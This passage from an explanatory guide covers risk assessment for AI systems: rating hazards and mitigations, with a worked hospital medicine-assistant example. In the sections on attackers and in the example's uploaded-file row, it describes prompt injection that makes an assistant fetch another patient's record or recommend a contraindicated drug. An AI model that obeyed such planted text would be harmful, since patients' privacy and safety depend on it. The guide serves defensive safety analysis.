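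Few companies have set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The scores cover only published commitments, so a company may have stricter internal limits.

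### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Testing is the obvious way to choose a letter, but it takes a great many tests to support a low one. Suppose a team runs 3,000 test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

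After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

So 3,000 tests without a failure only bring a hazard to the border between C and D. Reaching E would take about 3 million. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 1 in 630, which puts the hazard in C. At a million conversations a day, a bound of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with nearly 1,000 failures a day.

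The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is often untrue. If a team writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, it has closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. If the team changes the model, it has to start the count again.

Testing on only a few cases from a group leaves a high upper bound on the miss rate for that group. Suppose the mole app's developers test it on 3,000 melanomas, 60 of them on dark skin, and the app catches them all. The upper bound on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000 overall, but 3/60, or 5%, for dark skin. The hazard in Khlaaf's skin-cancer row concerns patients with dark skin, so the letter should be based on those 60 cases rather than all 3,000.

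For rare and catastrophic harms, nobody will run enough tests to justify an E this way. The analyst needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all or that an independent safeguard would stop it.

### The case against risk matrices

Even with good estimates, the grid can put hazards in the wrong order. In the best-known criticism, a 2008 paper, the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than a tenth, and sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which the matrix in MIL-STD-882C reverses the order of two hazards involving environmental damage.

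The current military matrix can do the same. Take two hazards that threaten only money:

| | Loss | Probability | Code and level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hazard | $10 million | 2 in a million | 1D, Serious | $20 |
| Second hazard | $90,000 | 1 in 2 | 4A, Medium | $45,000 |

The matrix ranks the first hazard higher, although its expected loss is 2,250 times smaller.

Cox claimed that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the likelier hazards are also the milder ones. For example, a simple matrix might split probability and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, at 0.5, and rate a hazard Low if both are low and Medium if only one is high. A hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 would be Medium, even though the product of the two is 0.09, smaller than the 0.14 for a Low hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35. In both cases, probability and severity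 add up to 0.75. If that is true of all the hazards, every Medium hazard has a smaller product than every Low one, so the matrix gets all of those comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains Cox's argument, says this pattern is common because many situations mix frequent small problems with rare large ones. AI products seem likely to fit it, since a chatbot often makes trivial mistakes and might very occasionally contribute to a death.

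Leveson thinks the larger problem is that nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new system, because past data describe older designs used in other ways. She also cites psychological research showing that people judge an event unlikely when they can't easily imagine how it would happen. This is a serious weakness for AI, because new models often fail in ways nobody has imagined.

Her examples come from projects on which her group used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), her method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, citing backup hardware and careful software development. Backup hardware helps when a part wears out, but not when the main and backup computers share a design error. The assessment also rated a loss of communications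 as fairly unlikely, although such a loss had contributed to a 1994 friendly-fire accident involving Black Hawks.

In another case, those in charge ignored an STPA analysis of a naval vessel's positioning system, and the vessel went into service based on its official risk assessment. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident sounds like a scenario her group's method had identified.

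Leveson calls the evidence from these two projects anecdotal, and she chose it to support a method she invented. Two projects are too few to show how often risk matrices are right. Leveson also knows of no scientific evaluation of the matrix's accuracy, which is a fairly serious gap for a tool that has been in use for decades.

Most people who defend matrices also use them. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices give some consistency, direct decision-makers to the biggest risks, and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating. He agrees with Cox's conclusions but says the criticisms he discusses apply to badly designed matrices. That reply is inadequate, because the Pentagon's current matrix ranks the $20 hazard described earlier higher than the $45,000 one.

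A better defense is that a matrix does not have to rank hazards by expected loss. The Department of Defense may reasonably care more about a rare disaster than about frequent small losses that add up to more. It also uses the levels mainly to decide who must sign for a risk, and a rough sorting may be good enough for that. The labeler's score is also useful even if it is rough, because when one analyst writes 1 and another writes 3, they have to explain what harm each had in mind. The scores are much less suitable for ranking hazards within a band, and adding or averaging them makes no sense.

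### Scoring control instead of probability

For software, the Department of Defense uses a second grid that replaces probability with the software's degree of control, divided into five categories. The examples here are versions of a bank's payment assistant.

| Control category | Meaning | Example | Level if Catastrophic | Level if Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It acts, and nothing can intervene in time | Sends irreversible payments | 1 | 1 |
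| 2 Semi-autonomous | It acts, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | Puts payments in a one-hour queue that a separate fraud system can stop | 1 | 2 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, and there are several independent safeguards | Drafts payments for a clerk to release, within limits set by other software | 2 | 3 |
| 4 Influential | It informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Summarizes an account's recent activity | 3 | 4 |
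| 5 No safety impact | It has no control and gives no safety information | Chooses the font for a statement | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Level 2 omits the code analysis, and level 3 also omits the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety testing, and level 5 requires no further analysis or testing.

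This suits AI agents well in one respect, because a bank can usually establish whether its assistant can send money without approval, even if it doesn't know how often the assistant will make a mistake. The categories also separate the drafting assistant from the sending one, which Khlaaf's five context fields could not do. But the clerk has to actually check the assistant's work rather than approve everything by reflex.

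The approach works less well for systems that only produce text. It was designed with machinery in mind, so a chatbot that gives advice would probably count as Influential, even if thousands of people follow the advice. For a potentially fatal hazard, this would put the chatbot at level 3, two levels below an autonomous machine.

The required checking also doesn't suit neural networks. Engineers can analyze the code that trains and runs a model, but Khlaaf points out that the usual techniques, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, don't carry over to what the model has learned. Since software with incomplete level 1 work counts as a High risk, any autonomous AI system that could kill someone would, on a strict reading, be High risk until better methods exist. That rating may be right, but a company trying to launch a product is unlikely to adopt the strict reading.

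Leveson rejects substituting rigor for probability. She argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, and that careful development only produces software that implements those requirements faithfully. Her objection is weaker against the top three levels here, which include analysis of the requirements. It still applies if the engineers leave the same dangerous situation out of both the requirements and the analysis.

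An appendix to the standard rates the risk of a software defect more simply, by counting the independent safeguards that remain between the defect and a Catastrophic or Critical accident. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one does, Medium if two do, and Low if three do. A team could adapt this to an AI agent without estimating any failure rates. Ensuring that the safeguards are independent is the difficult part, because two filters built on the same language model may well miss the same request.

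Leveson's own proposal is similar. She would keep the matrix but base likelihood on the strength of the available controls, in four ranks: the design eliminates the cause, the design reduces it, the system or its operators detect it and respond, or the only controls are training and procedures. In a NASA study of crewed space missions, her team rated how hard each hazard would be to mitigate and how well the mitigation would work, because the missions were too new to have an accident record. They then combined the ratings with weighted averages, which repeats the problem of doing arithmetic on ordinal scores.

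### NVIDIA's 1-to-64 score

The chipmaker NVIDIA, one of the 12 companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues, does multiply its scores. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the method in a version that applies from August 2025. Each hazard gets a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is rated from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other four factors is rated 0.5, 1 or 2, with 2 the worst. A hazard gets the maximum score, 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64, if it has a high probability, happens instantly and at random, does permanent damage and comes from a latent fault (the worst rating for detectability).

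Unlike the HRI, the formula includes how hard a fault is to detect. A fault that people notice at once is usually less dangerous than one that stays hidden for months, and an engineer can lower the score by making a fault easier to detect.

However, the formula doesn't account for the size of the harm. It defines severity as duration plus speed of onset, so an app that instantly and permanently deletes one holiday photo gets the maximum of 4, the same as a machine that kills 100 people. NVIDIA partly makes up for this in an earlier step, where it rates the whole product from 1 to 5 by its use, capabilities and autonomy, and sends products rated 5 to an independent committee. But a trivial hazard and a deadly one in the same product can still get the same score.

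The frequency scale is also very compressed. "High probability" counts for only four times as much as "very low probability", whereas in the military example table the top and bottom levels differ by a factor of at least 100,000. Simkin and colleagues concede that the exact score of a single risk gives little insight, and say the scores are useful for comparing risks across models. But the point values are arbitrary, and a different choice could change the order in such a comparison.

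The sample entry, for a model that could spread disinformation, has an initial score of 49. The formula cannot produce that score, and the nearest possible ones are 48 and 64, so 49 may be a mistake for 48. The entry lists three mitigations (blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output) and gives a remaining score of 5. To reduce the score from 48 to 5, those mitigations would have to lower the frequency from "high" to "very low", and the entry includes no test result to support that.

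## How does the table deal with attackers?

A hazard table treats an attack like an accident, with the same fields and probability letters. This works fairly well for recording what an attack could do, but badly for rating its probability, because attackers choose their targets and change tactics when defenses improve.

### Safety and security

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often hostile people, from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers should translate the two words, credits Bloomfield and Rushby with a similar distinction. It adds that a security event can become a safety accident. For example, a stranger who takes over a car's steering by radio has breached its security, and if the car then hits someone, the breach has also caused a safety accident.

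*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead separates safety from security by intent. It compares two ways of protecting a message. A checksum is a short number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates to see whether noise on the line has changed anything. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one randomly garbled message in four billion. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

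The two definitions can give different answers for the same hazard. In the weapons row of the Codex table, a customer asks for weapons software and the model writes it. This is a safety problem by Khlaaf's definition, because the system's output harms the world. It is harder to classify by intent, because the customer means harm but hasn't attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, as Lin and colleagues' definition of a security problem requires. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, also found inconsistent definitions across three older industries: power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications. A team should make sure the table has a row for such a hazard before debating whether to call it safety or security.

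### Can a hazard table contain a threat model?

Khlaaf argues that the table can often cover attackers, if harm is the main concern. A threat that could lead to harm is also a hazard, so a complete list of hazards would include it. Security specialists would still do their own threat modeling, but as part of the larger safety assessment. The assets field allows for threats that hurt only the company, such as theft of the model.

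This argument shows that threats fit in the table, but the people filling it in may still miss them. Security engineers have their own methods for finding threats. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) describes one that starts with a diagram of how data moves through the product, usually with 10 to 150 elements. Engineers mark the "trust boundaries", where data passes between parts with different privileges, then check each element against the relevant items on the STRIDE list: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

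Khlaaf's template lists vectors but has no diagram of how they connect. An analyst could consider both the API and the training data without noticing that customers' API requests go into the next training set, which would let any customer tamper with the model.

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, are more skeptical about combining safety and security. They report that engineers had not widely adopted any unified method, mainly because such methods ignore differences in process, language and philosophy, and they propose keeping the two kinds of work independent. Khlaaf's proposal is less ambitious than a full merger, since security specialists keep their methods, but someone still has to translate their findings into rows of the table.

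### What DREAD and CVSS measure

Khlaaf also objects to using security scores to rank AI harms. One proposal for AI "bug bounties" (rewards for people who report problems) did this with a scheme called DREAD, which rates a threat from 0 to 10 on damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The version in *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) adds up the five ratings. A flaw that lets an attacker destroy the whole system but is hard to discover can therefore score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 0 = 40. A harmless prank that anyone can find and play on every user also scores 40 (0 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10).

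Shostack, who ran the threat-modeling process at Microsoft, complained that DREAD seemed to add numbers without defining their scales, which could make an assessment "appear algorithmic when it's not". Microsoft has since moved to STRIDE, though other organizations still use DREAD.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a known software flaw from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page says that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database supplies only the part of the score that describes the flaw, not how much the flaw matters to a particular organization, so a hospital and a chess club running the same software would see the same number.

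Khlaaf mainly criticizes both schemes for rating individual vulnerabilities rather than the design. For example, the mole app's shortage of training images could kill someone, but CVSS cannot score that shortage because an attacker has no flaw to exploit.

The schemes may not suit attacks on language models either. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) rated 56 such attacks with DREAD, CVSS and two other schemes, and found that the scores barely varied. However, it averaged ratings from three language models, which would itself reduce some of the variation. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a test of malicious add-ons for AI agents, add-ons that exposed data had a mean CVSS score of only 1.84 out of 10. The security organization OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents, but it still scores vulnerabilities, so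 Khlaaf's point about design presumably applies to it too.

These are good reasons not to rank AI harms by DREAD or CVSS, but they don't rule out threat modeling. Khlaaf wants designs to be examined, and STRIDE is a tool for doing that. She also calls security scores subjective, but the HRI can be criticized for the same reason.

### The dispute over "red teaming"

In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organization to see whether its defenders notice and respond. AI developers use the same term for probing a language model for harmful output and then updating the model. Khlaaf objects that such probing explores the harm a model might do but doesn't measure how ready anyone is to fight off an attack. She suggests calling it "boundary testing" or "stress testing", terms engineers use for checks with extreme or unusual inputs.

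The AI meaning of "red teaming" has persisted anyway. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have made red teaming a standard part of evaluation. Practitioners still describe it in different ways. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), a risk-management expert compared it to content moderation, while people at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) presents AI red teaming as a new discipline that tries to cover a model's whole "harm surface", but says it lacks a coherent theory. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on its scope or on how to judge the results. It also reports a concern that some red teaming is for show.

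Khlaaf's alternative names aren't quite right either. A stress tester can work through a list of extreme inputs, but someone trying to trick a chatbot adjusts to each refusal, as an attacker would. A report can avoid this problem by describing what the testers did. "Red teaming" covers both "Ten people spent two days trying to get another patient's records" and "We took over a test account and timed how long staff took to notice", which support different claims.

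### Where the attacker goes in the table

None of Khlaaf's three example rows describes an attack, although the fields can hold one. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides an attack into a precondition, an execution phase and a final impact, which match the template's hazard description, trigger event and potential effects. In one of the paper's examples, a medical assistant consults outside sources without screening them for hidden instructions (the description). Someone plants an instruction in one of those sources (the trigger), and the assistant recommends a drug that the patient must not take (the effects).

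The attacker is harder to enter in the table. The "users/agents" field has no role for an outsider who plants instructions, and no field records the attacker's goals, skill or access. The vector doesn't separate attacks from accidents, because it covers every route by which harm can arise. "Training data" is the right vector both for a shortage of images and for images that someone has deliberately corrupted, although a shortage calls for more data and corruption calls for control over who can change the data.

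Shostack's experience suggests that some of this loss is tolerable. He writes that attackers' resources, abilities and motives are hard to estimate for widely used software, because different customers face different threats. Many engineers found the advice to "think like an attacker" meaningless, and he compares it to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. Access is easier to establish, because a company can find out who is able to change its training data even if it doesn't know who would want to. Access is therefore the first thing to add to the template.

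### An attacker's probability is a choice

The probability letters assume that harm happens at some rate, which makes sense for noise on a line. The checksum would get an E (Improbable) against noise, but an A (Frequent) against an attacker who recalculates it every time.

Test results can mislead in the same way. As the previous section explained, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse and share whatever worked, so the original rate is no longer a good guide to how often later attempts will succeed.

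Mitigations are also less effective against attackers who can adapt. Suppose three routes into a system work 40%, 30% and 5% of the time. If people tried them at random, the average success rate would be 25%, and blocking the best route would cut it to about 12%. An attacker who knows the odds would start with the best route and switch to the second if the first were blocked, so the success rate would fall only from 40% to 30%.

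In a table with one row per route, blocking one route would improve its letter, but the next-best route should get a worse letter because attackers will now use it more. Khlaaf tells teams to recalculate scores after each set of mitigations, but no field links the rows that lead to the same harm.

### Attack trees for a medical assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi start from the attacker's goal. Their system is a language model that answers medical questions and is connected to patient records, outside services, and an "orchestrator" that plans and carries out tasks. They consider three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to the service.

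Each goal is the root of an attack tree, whose branches are the ways to achieve it. The attacker needs only one branch at an "or" node but all of them at an "and" node. For example, corrupting the model through its training data requires access to the data, a retraining schedule and weak filtering, so removing any one of these blocks that path. The tree also helps engineers see when several attacks depend on the same weakness, which can be hard to notice when the attacks are in separate rows of a table.

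The published study scores only the first goal, which it divides into four risks. Likelihood and impact each run from 1 to 5, and the score is their product.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

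Likelihood depends on how much medical knowledge the attack requires and how technically difficult it is. Nagaraja and Bahsi score the most feasible attack path instead of averaging all of them. For misdiagnosis, that path is prompt injection, or giving the model text that overrides its instructions. It gets a likelihood score of 4 because it requires no medical knowledge and only ordinary access.

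They note that the score would change if the hospital hardened the prompt interface, because another path would become the easiest. They rate intercepting a user's web session at 3, which suggests that the misdiagnosis score would fall only to 15. They rate an insider who could hijack sessions at 4, which would keep the score at 20.

This handles adaptation much better than separate rows do, but the numbers are still rough. Multiplying them has the same problem as multiplying HRI categories. The medication risk gets an impact of 4, although an unsafe dose of a heart drug, one of the study's examples, could be life-threatening and so qualify for a 5. The "likelihood" score mostly measures how easy an attack is, so a clinic that nobody wants to attack would get the same 4 as a famous hospital. The last risk doesn't need an attacker, since a bug that fails to clear the model's memory could mix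 up two patients. Nagaraja and Bahsi have yet to check their results with doctors and security practitioners.

### Rating feasibility instead of frequency

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, includes an explicit rating of how easy an attack would be. Engineers identify what an attacker could compromise, trace the attack paths to it, and rate each path's feasibility from very low to high. They rate the impact on road users from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They then combine feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. The safety ratings follow ISO 26262, according to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), so they are consistent with the industry's hazard tables.

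The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show that two of them rate every attack requiring physical access as "very low", however weak the component's protection. The other method adds points for five factors, with more points for a harder attack:

| Factor | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Over six months: 19 |
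| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public: 0 | Strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Multiple bespoke tools: 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

These ratings can also change suddenly, even when the hardware stays the same. Breier and Hou consider an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip's check on its software. With unlimited access to the chip, the first attacker scores 17 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for a total of 27, or very low feasibility. Once someone publishes the method, a later attacker needs a week at most, which lowers the total to 1 + 6 + 4 = 11, or high feasibility. If that attacker has to remove the part from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed,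 the window of opportunity adds 10 points, for a total of 21, or low feasibility.

The points at least show why the rating changed, which a move from E to B would not. The same thing probably happens faster with language models, because a follower may only need to copy some text.

Breier and Hou propose rules that would also help with AI. Engineers should normally rate an attack as if the attacker were copying a known method, and should give a component no credit for resisting attack until they have evidence that it does. The mole app's developers could not then lower a score just by adding a filter. After engineers close an easy attack path, they should reassess the harder ones it had made irrelevant.

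A team using Khlaaf's template could adopt most of this by adding the attacker's access to each attack row, replacing the probability letter with a feasibility rating, and grouping the rows that lead to the same harm. But accidents and attacks would then no longer share a scale, so a manager could not tell from the codes alone whether to deal first with a 2C accident or a critical attack of medium feasibility.

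## How is the table filled in for one deployment?

The hospital group in this example, its test results and its scores are invented, but the studies mentioned are real. The group plans an assistant that answers adult patients' questions about their medicines and books their appointments. It expects 200,000 conversations a month, or 2.4 million a year.

Patients type into the group's website and can upload documents such as discharge letters. The assistant can look up prescriptions, and it answers simple questions itself, such as how many tablets to take. If a question needs clinical judgment, such as whether two medicines are safe together, the assistant drafts an answer, which a nurse must approve before the patient sees it.

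### Step 1: Write the operational design domain

The team writes down what the assistant is for, and what it is not for, under the template's five categories.

| Category | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Questions about medicines the group has prescribed; appointments | Diagnosis, emergencies, new prescriptions, changes of dose |
| Users | Patients aged 18 or over; nurses who approve drafts | Anyone asking on behalf of someone else |
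| Vector | Typed messages, uploaded documents, prescription records, the booking system, the nurses' approval screen | Voice calls; any ability to edit a record |
| Protected characteristics | Adults of any age, with or without a disability, writing in English, Spanish or Somali | Children; other languages, for which the assistant offers an interpreter |
| Assets | Patient records, appointment slots, nurses' time, money | Payment details and staff records, which the assistant cannot reach |

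Anything placed outside the ODD still belongs in the hazard table. Parents will ask about their children's medicines whatever the hospital intends, so the team has to plan for those questions.

### Step 2: Choose the level of analysis and the team

Khlaaf lists several levels at which a team can assess a system: product specifications, architecture and design, implementation, hardware, and operation and maintenance. The hospital group buys its model from a vendor and can't inspect how the vendor trained it, so it chooses architecture and design, which covers what the assistant can access and who checks it. It also chooses operation and maintenance, because a design document won't show how busy the nurses are.

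Khlaaf recommends splitting the work among people from policy, safety, security, engineering and law. The hospital group adds two pharmacists, one of whom speaks Somali, and a nurse who will work through the approval queue. The nurse points out that the five nurses on duty each have two hours a day for approvals. The group expects 800 drafts a day, which leaves 45 seconds for each draft.

### Step 3: Walk the categories and write the rows

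The team considers the items in pairs, one from each list. "Language" and "trained model" lead to the Somali row below, and "age" and "input data" lead to the row about children. A real table would have dozens of rows.

| Field | Somali doses | Child's dose | Uploaded file | Hurried nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
| Hazard source | System design: the model writes doses in its own words | Application: foreseeable use outside the ODD | System design: access to records | System design: approval screen and staffing |
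| Hazard description | The assistant gets more doses wrong in Somali than in English | The assistant knows the account holder's age, but not who will take the medicine | The assistant may obey text in a file, and its login can open any patient's record | Nurses have 45 seconds for each draft |
| Trigger event | A patient asks in Somali how much blood thinner to take | A parent asks for a dose and mentions only that "she weighs 14 kilos" | Someone uploads a letter with hidden text telling the assistant to fetch another patient's record | A nurse approves a draft without reading it, and the draft misses a dangerous combination of medicines |
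| Application/domain | Human health | Human health | Human health | Human health |
| Users/agents | End user (harmed) | End user (asks); child (harmed; role added by the team) | Outsider with a patient account (attacks; role added by the team); data subject (harmed) | Human in the loop, corrective (expected to catch the error); end user (harmed) |
| Vector | Trained model | Input data | Input data; API to the records | User interface; management |
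| Protected characteristics | Language: affected group | Age: affected group | Health status: what the record reveals | None found |
| Assets | Monetary: compensation | Monetary: compensation | Data: patient records | Human resources: nurses' time |
| Potential effects | Bleeding, stroke or death | Liver damage or death | Distress, blackmail or discrimination | Poisoning or death |

### Step 4: Score each row

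The team defines its scale before scoring anything. Severity 1 means death or permanent disability, and severity 2 includes exposure of a medical record. The decisions follow the Codex bands. The letters stand for the number of serious harms per year across the whole service: A is 100 or more, B is 10 to 100, C is one to 10, D is less than one a year, and E is less than one a century. The Department of Defense requires its own programs to document numerical definitions like these.

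| Row | Test before any mitigation | Expected serious harms a year | HRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali doses | 20 of 500 answers gave a wrong dose (4%) | 12,000 questions × 4% × 1/4 × 1/10 = 12 | 1B |
| Child's dose | 40 of 400 questions got a dose instead of a refusal (10%) | 2,400 questions × 10% × 1/4 × 1/10 = 6 | 1C |
| Uploaded file | 6 of 50 files exposed a record | See below | 2A |
| Hurried nurse | 4 of 2,000 drafts were dangerous (0.2%); nurses approved 90 of 200 errors planted by the team (45%) | 288,000 drafts × 0.2% × 45% × 1/10 = 26 | 1B |

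In the first two tests, the pharmacists judged a quarter of the failures dangerous (5 of the 20 wrong Somali doses and 10 of the 40 doses given for children). The factor of 1/10 is a guess that one dangerous answer in ten would cause serious harm, because many patients would notice that the answer contradicts the label on the box. All four codes are Unacceptable. If only one dangerous answer in 100 caused serious harm, the child row would fall to 1D, but the Somali and nurse rows would still be Unacceptable.

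The invented Somali result is milder than some real ones. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* found that 92% of the AI-translated sections in Somali had errors that could affect a patient's care, compared with 13% of those translated by professionals. In Spanish, the figure was 7% for both, so the hospital could not have used a good result in Spanish to judge the Somali translations.

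The team tests real Somali questions instead of machine-translated English ones. Translation errors can change models' scores. In *HealMed* (2026), a set of medical questions in nine languages, scores on the multiple-choice and logic questions shifted by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 percentage points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu after bilingual medical experts corrected the machine translations.

Most of the 40 failures in the child row came from questions that only hinted at a child. This is a known weakness. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from adults writing for them. The model recognized adult writers 76% of the time.

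The team gives an A to any attack that someone with an ordinary patient account can repeat. It doesn't turn the six successful files into a yearly rate, because an attacker can keep trying and then reuse whatever works.

The nurses' 45% is also plausible. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians read short fictional cases with AI recommendations, about half of which were deliberately wrong. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), even though they reported trusting those less. The participants came from a paid online panel and weren't treating real patients, so nurses at work might do better, or worse if they are busier.

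People can catch far more errors than this. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Messages to patients are shorter than notes, but the hospital's nurses have only 45 seconds for each message.

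### Step 5: Turn mitigations into safety requirements

The team looks for design changes before turning to warnings and training, the obvious mitigations, which the military standard ranks last. It writes each design change as a requirement that a tester can check.

| Row | Weak mitigation | Safety requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali doses | A notice that translations may contain errors | Software shall copy every dose from the patient's prescription into a sentence that a Somali-speaking pharmacist has checked | No wrong dose in 3,000 real questions |
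| Child's dose | A banner saying "adults only" | The assistant shall give doses only for medicines on the account holder's own record, and otherwise offer a call with a pharmacist | A dose in no more than 10 of 1,000 questions about children |
| Uploaded file | An instruction telling the model to ignore commands in files | The records server shall refuse any request for a record other than the logged-in patient's | No record released in 10,000 forbidden requests sent straight to the server |
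| Hurried nurse | A reminder to read carefully | The "Approve" button shall stay locked for two minutes | Nurses approve no more than 3 of 200 planted errors |

The team gets the pass marks by working backward from the letter it needs. For the child row to reach D, serious harms have to stay below one a year. If p is the share of questions that get a dose, then

2,400 × p × 1/4 × 1/10 < 1, so p < 1.7%

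The team rounds this down to 1%, or 10 questions in 1,000.

The requirement for uploaded files doesn't mention the model. Hidden text in a file may still trick the assistant into requesting another patient's record, but the server will refuse. Testers can therefore attack the server directly, which gives a much clearer result than trying thousands of documents designed to trick the assistant.

Fixed sentences can still be mistranslated. AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, spanish-language medicine labels* summarizes a 2010 study of pharmacy labels produced by commercial translation software. Half of the labels had at least one error, and one patient instruction changed from "once a day" to eleven times a day because *once* means "eleven" in Spanish. The requirement therefore specifies who must check the sentences.

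For the nurse row, the team considers training but doesn't rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. Even the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

The locked button is a version of the delays that Khlaaf and colleagues suggested to stop programmers "falling asleep at the wheel" with Codex. The team also decides that nurses will correct drafts by hand instead of telling the model what to change. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) tried both methods with nine eye doctors who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Instructing the model took less effort than editing by hand, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

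### Step 6: Rescore, and look for new hazards

The first three rows pass their tests.

| Row | Test after mitigation | Expected serious harms a year | HRI after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali doses | No wrong dose in 3,000 questions, so at most about 0.1% by the rule of three | 12,000 × 0.1% × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.3 | 1D |
| Child's dose | 5 of 1,000 questions got a dose (0.5%) | 2,400 × 0.5% × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.3 | 1D |
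| Uploaded file | The server refused all 10,000 requests | No estimate; the D allows for an undiscovered bug in the server | 2D |

The nurse row fails. Locking the button for two minutes reduces the number of planted errors that nurses approve from 90 to 10 out of 200, or 5%. But the assistant still writes 576 dangerous drafts a year. If nurses approve 5% of those and one in ten approved drafts causes serious harm, the result is 2.9 serious harms a year (576 × 5% × 1/10). That puts the risk at 1C, which is still Unacceptable.

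The lock also creates a new hazard. Five nurses with two hours a day each can review 300 drafts a day at two minutes per draft. The assistant produces 800, so the queue grows by 500 a day. After a week it holds 3,500 drafts, nearly 12 days' work. The nurses find about two urgent questions a day in the queue, or 720 a year, such as one from a patient who has taken a double dose of a heart medicine. If one in ten leads to serious harm because the answer comes too late, that is 72 cases of serious harm a year, so the team adds a fifth row, "urgent question waits in the queue", rated 1B.

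The Department of Defense warns that mitigations designed for one discipline may create hazards in another. Here the screen's designers wanted nurses to slow down, but the people running the service needed them to keep up. Each group needed the other's numbers to find the problem.

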